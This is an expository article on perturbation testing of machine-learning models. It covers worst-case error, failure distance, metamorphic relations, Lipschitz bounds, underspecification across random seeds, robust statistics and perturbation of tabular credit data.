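# Perturbation testing as a measure of how wrong a model can be and how badly it can fail

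## What a perturbation test measures

Perturbation testing is a way to find where a machine-learning model fails, how large its errors can become and how often they occur. A tester changes the model's inputs in controlled ways and records how the outputs change. Researchers have applied the method to tables of numbers, medical scans and written questions.

A model, for this purpose, is a function. It takes an input, such as the description of a house, and returns an output, such as a price. Training fits the function to examples whose correct answers people already know. A loss is the rule that turns a wrong output into a number, often the square of the gap between the predicted value and the true one. To judge a finished model, developers usually set some examples aside before training, run the model on them and average the loss. That average is the held-out error. For $n$ examples with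 inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, the squared version is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)^2,$$

where $f$ is the model.

Held-out error is a poor guide to a model's largest error, partly because an average can be small even when one error is very large. Suppose a model misprices 999 houses by 5 and one house by 1,000 (all prices here are in thousands). Its mean absolute error is just under 6, slightly better than that of a model that misprices every house by 6. Held-out examples also normally come from the same source as the training examples, so a kind of house that is missing from one set is probably missing from the other. A perturbation test creates some of the inputs that neither set contains.

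### The steps of a test

The tester starts with one input and picks a perturbation family, which is one kind of change, such as blurring a photograph, adding noise to a column of numbers, or paraphrasing a sentence. The tester also sets a budget, the largest change the test allows. A program generates changed copies of the input, the tester checks that they are valid, and the model runs on each. The tester then compares the new outputs with the original output, or with the correct answers, and summarises the differences.

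Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, express the budget as a fraction of each variable's standard deviation. For a variable with a standard deviation of 1, a 2% budget keeps the change within 0.06 of the original value 99.7% of the time. (Strictly this is a scale and not a limit, because the random noise they use has no hard edge.)

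A perturbation is valid if it yields a possible input whose correct answer is known. To keep perturbations valid, Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, leave categories such as gender unchanged, since changing one would alter the meaning of the whole record, and round whole-number variables back to whole numbers. Text can be perturbed invalidly in more ways. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, found that their misspelling routine had turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, while the test still expected the same answer. A different answer to that question isn't clear evidence that the model failed. To allow for doubtful cases, *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) adds verdicts such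 as "out of domain" and "inconclusive" to the usual pass and fail.

A perturbation can also leave an input unchanged. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) found that their two-degree rotation did not alter any of their small retinal scans. Anyone who had not compared the images before and after would have recorded perfect stability under rotation.

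The choice of summary can change which models appear most robust. Levene and Harris added noise to the inputs of five networks and plotted a 95% upper limit on each network's error, as a multiple of its error without noise. For a network that predicts cancer deaths from the calendar year, the limit doubled at noise of about 0.05 standard deviations, sooner than for any other network. For a heart-disease classifier, it had not quite doubled at a full standard deviation. Yet their overall robustness index ranks the cancer network first and the heart-disease network fourth. The index compares the shapes of the curves after a rescaling that removes their heights, so a curve that rises late scores well however far the error climbs. Measuring how wrong a model can be requires the heights.

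### Four different results

For example, a model might price a house with 100 square metres of floor at 210 when it is worth 200. A surveyor's mistake would change the recorded area but not the house, so the tester varies the recorded area and keeps the correct answer at 200. For recorded areas of 98, 99, 101, 102 and 103, the model returns 208, 209, 211, 212 and 260. Any error above 40 counts as a failure. These five runs give information about four different quantities.

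| Result | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average output change | Mean absolute difference between the output on the perturbed input and the output on the original | 11.2 |
| Worst-case error | Largest error over all inputs the budget allows | At least 60 |
| Failure distance | Size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model fail on this input | At most 3 square metres |
| Failure rate | Share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the model fails | 20%, if these five records are the only ones and equally likely |

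The "at least" and "at most" are needed because five runs are only a sample. A recorded area of 102.5 might give a price of 300, which would raise the worst-case error and shorten the failure distance. Prakash R and colleagues point out that a tester can report the maximum over the sampled copies instead of an average, but that maximum is still a lower limit on the true worst case.

Average output change is easy to measure because it doesn't require correct answers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses a version of failure distance that doesn't require them either. It finds the smallest change that flips each predicted label, whether or not the label was right, and averages these distances over the data. Some authors instead report the smallest distance in a dataset, but *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) objects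 that removing a single example can change that figure.

An input with a short failure distance does not necessarily have a high failure rate, though people often treat the first as a sign of the second. One input may lie close to a single thin sliver of failures, while another lies further from any failure but fails in most directions once the change is large enough. Random noise will then cause the second input to fail more often. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) shows that distance and rate can disagree in this way whenever the boundary between a classifier's labels is curved. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) describes the difference using the probability $p$ that a prediction stays the same under random noise. A worst-case test determines only whether $p$ is below 1,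 so it gives the same result for an input that fails once in a million draws as for one that fails every second time.

Of the four, worst-case error measures how wrong the model can be. Random sampling tends to miss it, so testers also search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that an optimisation procedure has perturbed until the model gets them wrong. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021) encourages this search even where nobody expects an attacker, and recommends reporting average and worst-case performance together. How badly the model can fail also depends on its use. An overestimate of 60 matters little on a property website but may lead a bank to make a ruinous loan.

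### How the errors add up

Write $x'$ for the perturbed input, and $y$ and $y'$ for the correct answers before and after the change. The signed error on the perturbed input splits into three pieces:

$$f(x') - y' = \bigl(f(x) - y\bigr) + \bigl(f(x') - f(x)\bigr) + \bigl(y - y'\bigr).$$

The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$|f(x') - y'| \;\le\; |f(x) - y| + |f(x') - f(x)| + |y' - y|.$$

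The error after the perturbation is at most the original error, plus the output change, plus the change in the correct answer. The house is worth 200 before and after the perturbation, and the model predicts 210 and then 260, so the three terms are 10, 50 and 0. Their sum, 60, equals the error because the original error and the output change are both upward. If the second prediction were 160, the output change would still be 50 and the limit still 60, but the error would be only 40. If the new record described a real extension that raised the value to 215, a prediction of 260 would be wrong by 45, and the limit would be 75.

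Prakash R and colleagues make the same split, describing the deviation from the true response as a mixture of the model's original bias and its instability. Levene and Harris use separate formulas for the error under noise and the output change, and add that measuring robustness makes no sense for a model that fits its data poorly. The inequality shows why, since the error can be large when the first term is large, even if the second is small.

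When a perturbation does not change the correct answer, the change in the model's output can be no larger than the sizes of its errors on the original and perturbed inputs added together. If the model predicts 210 and 260 for the same house, at least one prediction must be off by 25 or more. The tester can work this out without knowing the price of the house.

### Stable and wrong

A small output change doesn't show that a model is right. In an invariance test, the input changes but the correct answer doesn't, so the output should stay the same. A model that prices every house at 200 passes every such test. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that a classifier that always predicts the same class is completely consistent, yet its accuracy can be as low as one divided by the number of classes. Prakash R and colleagues regard output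 that barely changes under large perturbations as a possible symptom of underfitting, meaning that the model has learned too little from its inputs.

Real models can come close to this. Kalita and Singh took four image networks already trained on everyday photographs, fitted a new final layer to retinal scans, and applied six mild perturbations. The networks' labels stayed the same about 91 to 93% of the time (roughly 90 to 92% without the rotation that changed nothing), but were correct for only 62 to 65% of the scans. Part of this gap arose because drusen, deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training images and a quarter of the test images. One network correctly labelled only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong labels for them were as stable as any others. Correcting for the mismatch in class frequencies closed about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy.

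Kalita and Singh also tested whether stability helps identify wrong predictions. Across four image datasets, a score based on stability ranked a random correct prediction above a random wrong one 82% of the time. The model's own confidence, which takes a single run to compute, did so 88% of the time. Stability beat confidence-based scores in some settings where noise or a deliberate attack had inflated the confidence, but on ordinary inputs it mostly gave the same information and took more computation.

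### Tests that expect a change

One remedy for the constant model is to perturb the input so that the right answer must change. The idea comes from software testing, where Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, wanted to find errors in programs whose output is hard to check. One of their examples is a program that solves a system of linear equations. Swapping two equations must leave the solution unchanged, while swapping two columns of coefficients must swap the two corresponding entries of the solution. They describe a faulty solver that correctly solves one system of three equations, so substituting its answer back into the equations would not reveal the fault, but reports "no solution" when two of the equations are swapped.

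Software testers now call such a rule a metamorphic relation. It states how the outputs must be related when the inputs are related in a given way. An invariance test requires the outputs to be equal. Other tests require them to differ or to change in a particular direction. For example, adding a negation should reverse an inference, and adding a cheerful sentence to a review should make its predicted sentiment more positive. The wording of the rule matters, because the constant model, which always gives the same output, fails both of these tests but would pass a weaker one, such as a rule that a larger floor area must not lower the predicted price.

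Perturbation tests are attractive because one relation can check any number of automatically generated inputs without anyone supplying the correct answers, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains. But the relation has to be true. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule that replacing a word with a synonym should not change a predicted sentiment label. That is reasonable for a label of "positive" or "negative", but Cho and colleagues note that replacing "great" with "superb" may rightly raise a sentiment score.

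Satisfying a true relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, as *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a testing tool, points out. A model that prices every house at exactly double its worth still reacts to every change in the right direction. Cho and colleagues measured how often test results and correctness disagreed in three older language models, including a 2023 version of GPT-4, using 36 relations and about 560,000 tests. The relation held in about 27% of the tests even though the original answer was wrong, and it broke in about 11% even though the original answer was right. Tests in the second group may find faults that a labelled dataset misses. When the researchers inspected a sample of more than 900 violations by hand, 62% were real faults, and faulty perturbations were the most common cause of the false alarms. The percentages will be different for newer models, but a model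 that gets a passage wrong will still often get the paraphrase wrong in the same way.

### Which inputs deserve a test

A perturbation test needs inputs to start from, and Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that machine-learning practice takes them too readily from whatever is common. A model with 99% accuracy can fail severely on the remaining 1%, and averaging helps to hide those failures. It gives every data point the same weight, so common cases dominate. It ignores context, so a missed stop sign counts the same whether or not there are cyclists in the picture. It also treats all mistakes as equal, although misclassifying a pedestrian is a much worse mistake for a self-driving car than misclassifying a can on the street. They also criticize tests on shifted data, since these still estimate how likely an error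 is under some reference distribution. They propose deliberately writing test cases for rare conditions, as software engineers do, and ranking them by the severity of a failure.

The position paper reports no experiment, but its central argument does not need one because it is about what an average can register. Once testers choose hard cases by hand, the share of cases that a model fails is no longer a failure rate in the sense defined above, because the cases were not drawn from a stated distribution. Ten failures out of twenty such cases show that the failures exist and what they look like, but not how often they occur in use. Small perturbations do not remove the need for hand-picked cases, because the perturbed data has the same gaps as the original data. For example, adding blur or noise to a photograph of an empty street will not put a pedestrian in it.

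## How errors in machine-learning models differ from errors in regression models

A tester who has the coefficients of a linear regression model can calculate the effect of any perturbation by hand, but few machine-learning models allow this. This difference only partly justifies the view that machine-learning models need perturbation tests more, although it is the usual reason given. Several faults that people attribute to machine learning also occur in regression, and some regression errors are larger.

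### The output change of a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j.$$

If the tester adds $d_j$ to each input, the constant and the original terms cancel, and the output change is

$$f(x+d) - f(x) = \sum_j \beta_j d_j.$$

The original input $x$ has dropped out, so a given change moves the output by the same amount for every borrower or every house.

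Suppose the budget applies to each input separately, so that every $d_j$ may lie anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The term $\beta_j d_j$ is then at most $\varepsilon|\beta_j|$. The tester reaches that value by moving the input the full distance, upwards if its coefficient is positive and downwards if it is negative. Since the inputs can move independently, all the terms can reach their maximum together:

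$$\max_{|d_j| \le \varepsilon} |f(x+d) - f(x)| = \varepsilon \sum_j |\beta_j|.$$

Suppose a model of the probability that a borrower defaults has coefficients of 0.3 and −0.2, and the budget lets each input change by up to 0.1. Raising the first input by 0.1 adds 0.03 and lowering the second by 0.1 adds 0.02, so the predicted probability rises by 0.05, the most the budget allows. If the budget instead limits the straight-line (Euclidean) length of the whole change to 0.1, the largest possible rise is $0.1 \times \sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2}$, or about 0.036.

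Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, extend this from the output change to the error. When the correct answer stays at $y$, the worst-case error is exactly

$$|y - f(x)| + \varepsilon \sum_j |\beta_j|.$$

A model's error after a perturbation is at most its original error plus the change in its output, and it may be smaller. A linear model always reaches this limit, because the tester can choose a perturbation direction that adds to the existing error.

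Many regression models are not linear in this strict sense. Logistic regression, which is often used to predict defaults, uses the formula to calculate the logarithm of the odds, then converts the result to a probability along an S-shaped curve. The slope of that curve is never more than a quarter, so a change of 0.05 in the log-odds changes the probability by at most 0.0125. If a regression contains squares or products of inputs, its slope depends on the values of the inputs, but can still be calculated with a short formula.

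### Jumps and layers

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of comparisons and returns one fixed number for each final group, or leaf. For example, a tree might return a default probability of 0.05 when a borrower's debt ratio is at most 0.50, and 0.40 when it is higher. A budget of 0.1 can move a borrower at 0.49 across the threshold, which raises the output by 0.35, seven times the linear model's maximum. A budget of 0.02 can cause the same jump. For a borrower at 0.30, even a budget of 0.1 can't change the output. The effect of a perturbation on a tree therefore depends on how close the input is to a threshold, and a small budget doesn't guarantee a small change.

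Neural networks usually change more gradually, and mathematicians describe how steeply a function can change by its Lipschitz constant. This is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. For the linear model above, with Euclidean distance, $L$ is about 0.36. The tree has no Lipschitz constant, because its output can jump by 0.35 over any distance, however short.

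A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function, the activation function, to each result. If one layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together can stretch it by at most 6. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, gives the usual form of this limit. The constant of a layer's matrix $W_k$ is its spectral norm $\sigma_{\max}(W_k)$, the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. If the activation functions never stretch a difference, then

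$$L \le \prod_k \sigma_{\max}(W_k).$$

The product of the spectral norms is easy to compute but can be far higher than the true Lipschitz constant. For example, a small network can feed $x$ to one unit and $-x$ to another, apply ReLU (a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero) to both, and subtract the second result from the first. Its output is always $x$, so its true constant is 1. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of $\sqrt{2}$, so the product is 2. Ten copies in a row still return $x$, but the product is now 1,024. The product is too high because it is calculated as if both units could respond fully to the same change, but one of them always outputs zero.

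*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives another reason why the product is a loose bound. It has to hold for every activation function with a constant of 1, including functions that slope downwards, which ReLU never does. Other methods, such as tracking intervals through the layers, give tighter bounds. A tester can also estimate the constant from below by taking the steepest slope at a finite sample of inputs, as *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) does. The true value lies between the upper and lower figures, which for a large network may be too far apart to be useful.

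### The argument for testing machine learning more

Prakash R and colleagues describe how the main worry in statistics changed. Early work on robustness dealt with simple models that might not suit the data. Larger samples and faster computers then made flexible models practical, and those can fit the noise in their training data. Penalties on complexity during training reduce the problem, but the paper argues that modellers still need ways to examine a model after fitting it. Spelled out, the case for perturbation tests has four premises:

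1. Nobody can read a complex fitted function from its coefficients.
2. The function can vary sharply between training points.
3. Held-out data do not settle how it behaves there.
4. Inputs with many dimensions offer many directions in which a small change might do harm.

None of the four claims is simply true of machine learning and false of regression. If they all were, perturbation tests would provide information that a regression modeller already has.

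### What a modeller can read from coefficients

The difference in readability comes more from the size of the models than from their type. A tree with two leaves is easier to understand than a regression with forty interaction terms. Anyone can print out the thresholds in a forest of 500 trees, but nobody could follow all their combinations.

Coefficients also give only the change in output, not the whole error, and the estimates themselves may be unreliable. *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (Box, 1979) mentions a published regression that did not account for the correlation between successive observations, which made the figures for the statistical significance of its coefficients about ten times too large. Everyone could read the model, but reading it did not reveal the mistake.

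### Between the training points and beyond them

When one input to a linear model rises and the others stay fixed, the output moves steadily in one direction. The output of a more flexible model can reverse direction over a small range of inputs, and Prakash R and colleagues propose counting such reversals as a sign of instability. On credit-card data, they found a regression model more stable than boosted trees or a neural network by most measures, though it predicted defaults less accurately.

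Outside the range of the training data, a linear regression can make larger errors than a machine-learning model. Suppose a linear model prices a house at 10 plus 2 for every square metre (in thousands, as before). It prices a house of 100 square metres at 210. If a clerk types 1,000 instead of 100, the price becomes 2,010, and larger typing errors would raise it without limit. An ordinary regression tree returns the average price of the training houses in a leaf, and a random forest averages the results of many such trees. If the training prices ran from 80 to 900, neither can return more than 900. If the house is worth 200, the linear model is wrong by 1,810 and the forest by at most 700.

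Not all other machine-learning models have this protection. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees, so their predictions can go somewhat beyond the range of the training prices, but they still have a ceiling. A network with ReLU units and an unrestricted output is made of linear pieces, and the outermost pieces can extend without limit. A ceiling can also cause errors, since a forest that cannot predict above 900 will badly underprice a real mansion worth 2,500. Which model has the larger worst-case error depends on the budget. With a small budget, the linear model has a smaller worst-case error than a tree with a steep jump, but the tree may do better if the budget allows misplaced digits.

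### What held-out data leave open

The best evidence for the argument comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They tested for this by training the same model repeatedly while changing only small details, usually the random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. If held-out accuracy determined how a model behaves, copies with the same accuracy should also perform about equally well on changed inputs.

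For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, all starting from one version already trained on a much bigger collection. They tested every copy on ImageNet's test photographs and on versions of those photographs perturbed at the highest severity level. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across the copies in brackets.

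| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The accuracy of the ResNet copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the originals. A copy's held-out accuracy revealed little about how well it would handle pixelation, since every confidence interval for the correlation between the two included zero. Accuracy on one kind of perturbation was also a poor guide to accuracy on another. However, all 50 copies lost a large part of their accuracy on pixelated images, and underspecification explains only why copies with different seeds differed, not the loss they shared.

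Some faults appear in every copy of a model, whichever random seed it was trained with. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so retraining with another seed would probably produce the same fault. Comparing copies trained with different seeds can miss such a fault, but a perturbation test that removes the ink could expose it.

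The researchers found similar variation in other fields. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The researchers also trained 100 versions of BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. Their scores varied far more on most tests that added misspellings, empty phrases or other complications. Accuracy on the standard test partly predicted accuracy on misspelled sentences, with a rank correlation of about 0.4, but for most of the other tests the correlation was close to zero.

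Later work has found the same pattern in a larger model. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition system that includes a two-billion-parameter language model six times, changing only the random seed. On held-out audiobook recordings, the share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points across the six runs. On Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings, it varied by 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error on the audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice. All six runs began with identical weights, so the variation came from the later training.

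More training data may reduce the seed's effect. When Ginjala and colleagues went from 460 hours of training speech to 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed had a smaller effect on the error gaps between demographic groups, but still had some. Quantity probably does not fully explain the reduction, because the seed's effect had grown between 100 and 460 hours. These estimates are rough because they come from six runs of one family of models. Common Voice also contains different recordings, not perturbed copies of the audiobooks, so the study supports the premise about held-out data more than it supports the value of perturbation tests.

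Regression models can be underspecified too, and D'Amour and colleagues give two examples. One is a textbook model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate and the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts show only how fast infections are growing. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with 10 infectious days gives the same early growth as a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days, so both fit the early data equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 4.5% in the second.

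The other example uses linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. Neighbouring genetic variants are often so strongly correlated that a modeller can choose one to represent the whole group. The researchers built 1,000 models that differed in which variants they used. All did about equally well on British test data, but their accuracy varied much more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135.

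Correlated inputs also affect the linear bound. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the training data. Coefficients of 0.5 and 0 give the same predictions on that data as coefficients of 5 and −4.5. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the output can change by up to 0.05 with the first pair and 0.95 with the second. Both pairs also give the same predictions on held-out data from the same source, but the difference is visible in the coefficients. With a neural network, a tester has to change the two inputs separately to see how much the output can change.

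D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the results of a stress test apply only to the trained model that was tested, not to its architecture or training method. When a developer retrains a model, its old perturbation results may therefore no longer apply, even if the held-out error is unchanged.

### Many inputs and many directions

Linear models with many inputs can also be fragile. The bound on how much the prediction can change depends on the sum of the absolute coefficients, so a thousand tiny coefficients can allow a larger change than two big ones. Ribeiro and Schön construct a case where the ordinary error approaches zero while the worst-case error grows without limit.

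In one example, the correct answer $y$ has a standard deviation of 1, and each of $m$ inputs equals $y/\sqrt{m}$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$. The model gives every input a coefficient of $1/\sqrt{m}$, which averages out the noise and leaves a mean squared error of $1/m$. But the coefficients add up to $\sqrt{m}$, so small changes to every input can produce a large change in the output. With 10,000 inputs, the typical error is 0.01, but changing each input by up to 0.1 can change the output by up to 10.

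The example is less alarming than it looks, because the inputs shrink as their number grows. With 10,000 inputs, each has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so a change of 0.1 is seven standard deviations. If the budget for each input is a tenth of its standard deviation, the output can change by about 0.14 however many inputs there are, which is still fourteen times the typical error. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.1. Having many inputs is dangerous only under a particular kind of budget. Ribeiro and Schön also show a case in which extra inputs make a model more robust under a Euclidean budget and less robust under a per-input budget.

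Machine-learning models differ from regression models in how a tester finds the worst direction in which to change an input. The signs of a linear model's coefficients give that direction, which is the same for every input. In a neural network, it can change from one input to the next, and random noise rarely matches it. It can also differ between models that look equally good. D'Amour and colleagues studied simplified neural networks with a random first layer. They chose a small shift of the inputs to harm one network, and its error roughly tripled. The same shift barely affected a second network, which had a different random first layer but the same error on unshifted inputs.

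### Constraints that narrow the gap

Developers can make a complex model more predictable with a monotonicity constraint, which prevents the output from falling, or from rising, when a chosen input rises. If predicted default risk never falls with debt and never rises with income, the highest risk within a per-input budget occurs at the highest debt and lowest income the budget allows, and the lowest risk occurs at the lowest debt and highest income. Running the model at those two points gives the exact range of predicted risk, however complicated the model is. But the constraint does not limit how much the output can change. The tree that jumps from 0.05 to 0.40 also satisfies the constraint on debt.

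A Lipschitz constraint limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) computes a Lipschitz constant for each layer separately and constrains those constants during training. If every layer's constant is at most 1, the whole network's is too, so the output can never change by more than the input does.

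A model with that guarantee must make errors where the correct answers change faster than its Lipschitz constant allows. If two inputs lie a distance $D$ apart and their correct answers are $y$ and $y'$, the absolute errors of a model with Lipschitz constant $L$ must add up to at least $|y - y'| - LD$. Suppose two borrowers lie 0.02 apart and their true default risks are 0.05 and 0.40. The absolute errors of a model with a constant of 1 must then total at least 0.33 on these borrowers.

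With such constraints, a neural network may need less testing than an unrestricted regression with many interactions. Perturbation tests are most justified when nobody can calculate the largest possible change in a model's output, as is the case for most large machine-learning models.

### Robustness to changed data and to changed inputs

Long before anyone attacked a neural network, statisticians were studying robustness, by which they usually meant that an estimate stays close to the truth when some of the data are wrong or the usual assumptions fail. Peter Huber began working on it in 1961, as Huber (2002) recalls in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, and Frank Hampel wrote his doctoral thesis on robust estimation in 1968. A perturbation test instead leaves the training data unchanged and alters the inputs to a fitted model.

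The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean of 3 and a median of 3. If the 5 becomes 500, the mean rises to 102 and the median stays at 3. Hampel's influence function measures this kind of sensitivity. Let $T(F)$ be the estimate for data with distribution $F$, and replace a small share $t$ of the data with observations at a single value $z$, written $\delta_z$. The influence of $z$ is

$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T\bigl((1-t)F + t\,\delta_z\bigr) - T(F)}{t}.$$

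For the mean, this equals $z$ minus the mean, which grows without limit as $z$ moves away. For the median it normally stays bounded.

The breakdown point measures resistance to larger amounts of bad data. It is the smallest share of the observations someone would have to replace to move the estimate as far as they liked. With five observations, the breakdown point is one in five for the mean and three in five for the median.

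A model can be robust to bad training data and fragile to changed inputs, or the reverse. A model that always predicts the mean of its training answers, the five numbers above, is unaffected by changes to its inputs, yet one false training answer moves every prediction from 3 to 102. Huber regression limits the influence of large errors, so a few false answers in the training data do little damage. But if the true relationship is steep, the fitted coefficient will rightly be large, and a small input error will change the output a lot.

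Box used a definition wide enough to cover both. He called a procedure robust if its answers are "insensitive to departures, of a kind which occur in practice, from ideal assumptions". Box compares the problem to the way an error in one quantity passes through a formula. The resulting error is roughly the size of the original error times the rate at which the output changes. For a linear model, this is the coefficient times the input change. Where the rate of change is small, even a large error in the input does little harm. (The rule fails at a tree's threshold, where there is no rate of change to multiply by.)

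Box adds that mathematics can show how a procedure responds to an error but not how often errors of each size occur in practice. Perturbation testing has the same limit. A tester can measure how a model responds to a misrecorded floor area, but needs a study of real surveys to learn whether surveyors are usually wrong by one square metre or by ten.

### Global sensitivity analysis

Global sensitivity analysis, a field that Andrea Saltelli did much to develop, comes closer to perturbation testing because it also runs a finished model on changed inputs. The analyst varies all the inputs across their whole ranges, according to stated distributions, and divides the variance of the output among them. When the inputs are independent, the share that comes from input $X_i$ acting alone is

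$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the output. In the linear model with coefficients of 0.3 and −0.2, if the inputs have equal variances, the shares are 0.09/0.13 and 0.04/0.13, or about 69% and 31%.

The method can also detect effects that changing one input at a time would miss. Suppose the output is the product of two independent inputs, both with a mean of zero. If a tester starts with both at zero and changes only one, the output does not change. Each input's own share, $S_i$, is also zero. The total index, which includes the effects an input has in combination with others, equals 1 for both inputs.

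Shares of variance do not measure the worst case, though. For example, a model's output might normally depend on a single input and have a variance of 1. A second, independent input adds 5 to the output, but only when it falls in the top 0.1% of its distribution. The second input can cause by far the most sudden jump in the output, yet it accounts for only about 2% of the variance.

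## Perturbing tabular data and locating unstable regions

A table of borrowers mixes sums of money, whole numbers and categories, and many of its columns depend on one another, so adding independent noise to every column can produce borrowers who could not exist. Prakash R and colleagues, who work on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, designed a method that avoids most of these impossible borrowers. It makes $K$ perturbed copies of every record, measures how far the model's predictions move, and uses the results to find the regions of the data where the model is least stable.

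### Noise that fits the table

For a numeric variable $j$, the noise added to copy $k$ of record $i$ is

$$\Delta x_{ikj} = b\,\sigma_j\,\epsilon_{ikj},$$

where $b$ is the budget, $\sigma_j$ is the variable's standard deviation, and $\epsilon_{ikj}$ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The draws for different variables have the same correlations as the data. If the bills of two successive months usually rise and fall together, the noise usually raises or lowers both. A value that lands outside the observed range goes back to the nearest end of it.

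Correlated noise keeps records plausible, but it can hide a fault. The linear model discussed earlier has coefficients of 5 and −4.5 on two inputs that are always equal in the training data. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves both inputs together, the output varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, just as it would with harmless coefficients of 0.5 and 0. A tester looking for this fault needs independent noise, which is less realistic. At the same size, it raises the output's standard deviation to 0.67 for the first model and leaves it at 0.05 for the second.

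Noise of one size can also be too large where the data are dense. A few enormous bills can raise the standard deviation of a column until 5% of it exceeds a typical small bill. The adaptive version of the method therefore sorts each variable into bins that hold equal shares of the data, computes a smoothed standard deviation $s_q$ for each bin $q$, and replaces $\sigma_j$ with

$$\tilde\sigma_{ij} = \frac{s_q}{\min(\max_q s_q,\ \sigma_j)}\,\sigma_j.$$

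Suppose a column has a standard deviation of 50 overall, 2 within a crowded bin and 80 within the sparse top bin. With a 5% budget, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the crowded bin and 4 in the top bin. The unadapted ("raw") method would use 2.5 for both.

The method also rounds whole-number variables, but rounding cancels any noise smaller than 0.5. For a variable with a standard deviation of 1, a 5% budget gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, so only a draw at least ten standard deviations from zero would change the rounded value. The researchers therefore enlarged the noise on whole-number variables, though their list of settings does not give the factor.

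Categories have no natural distance between them, and Prakash R and colleagues advise against perturbing them in most cases. Changing the season in a record, for example, should also change the temperature. When a test requires perturbing them, they define the distance between two categories as the difference in their average outcomes, scaled so that the largest distance is 1. They add these distances across variables, cap the total, and allow only combinations of categories that occur in the training data.

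In the paper's example, a set of credit-card customers, the scaling oddly gives very different distances to similar gaps in default rates. Customers with a university education defaulted at a rate of 23.5% and those with a high-school education at 25.6%, but the distance between them is only 0.12 because a small "others" group defaulted at 7.7%. Married customers defaulted at 23.5% and single ones at 21.2%, and their distance is 0.97 because no other pair of marital categories is much further apart. With three categorical variables, a 20% budget allows a total distance of 0.6. By this formula, the test can change a customer's education from university to high school, but it can't change a married customer to a single one or change anyone's sex.

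Restricting copies to known combinations excludes impossible customers, but it also excludes possible ones missing from the training data. A model may well fail on those missing customers.

### Prediction volatility

If $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for record $i$ and $\hat y_{ik}$ the prediction for its copy $k$, the root perturbed prediction volatility of the record is

$$\mathrm{rPPV}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat y_{ik}-\hat y_i)^2}.$$

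The average over all $n$ records is

$$\mathrm{ArPPV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{rPPV}_i.$$

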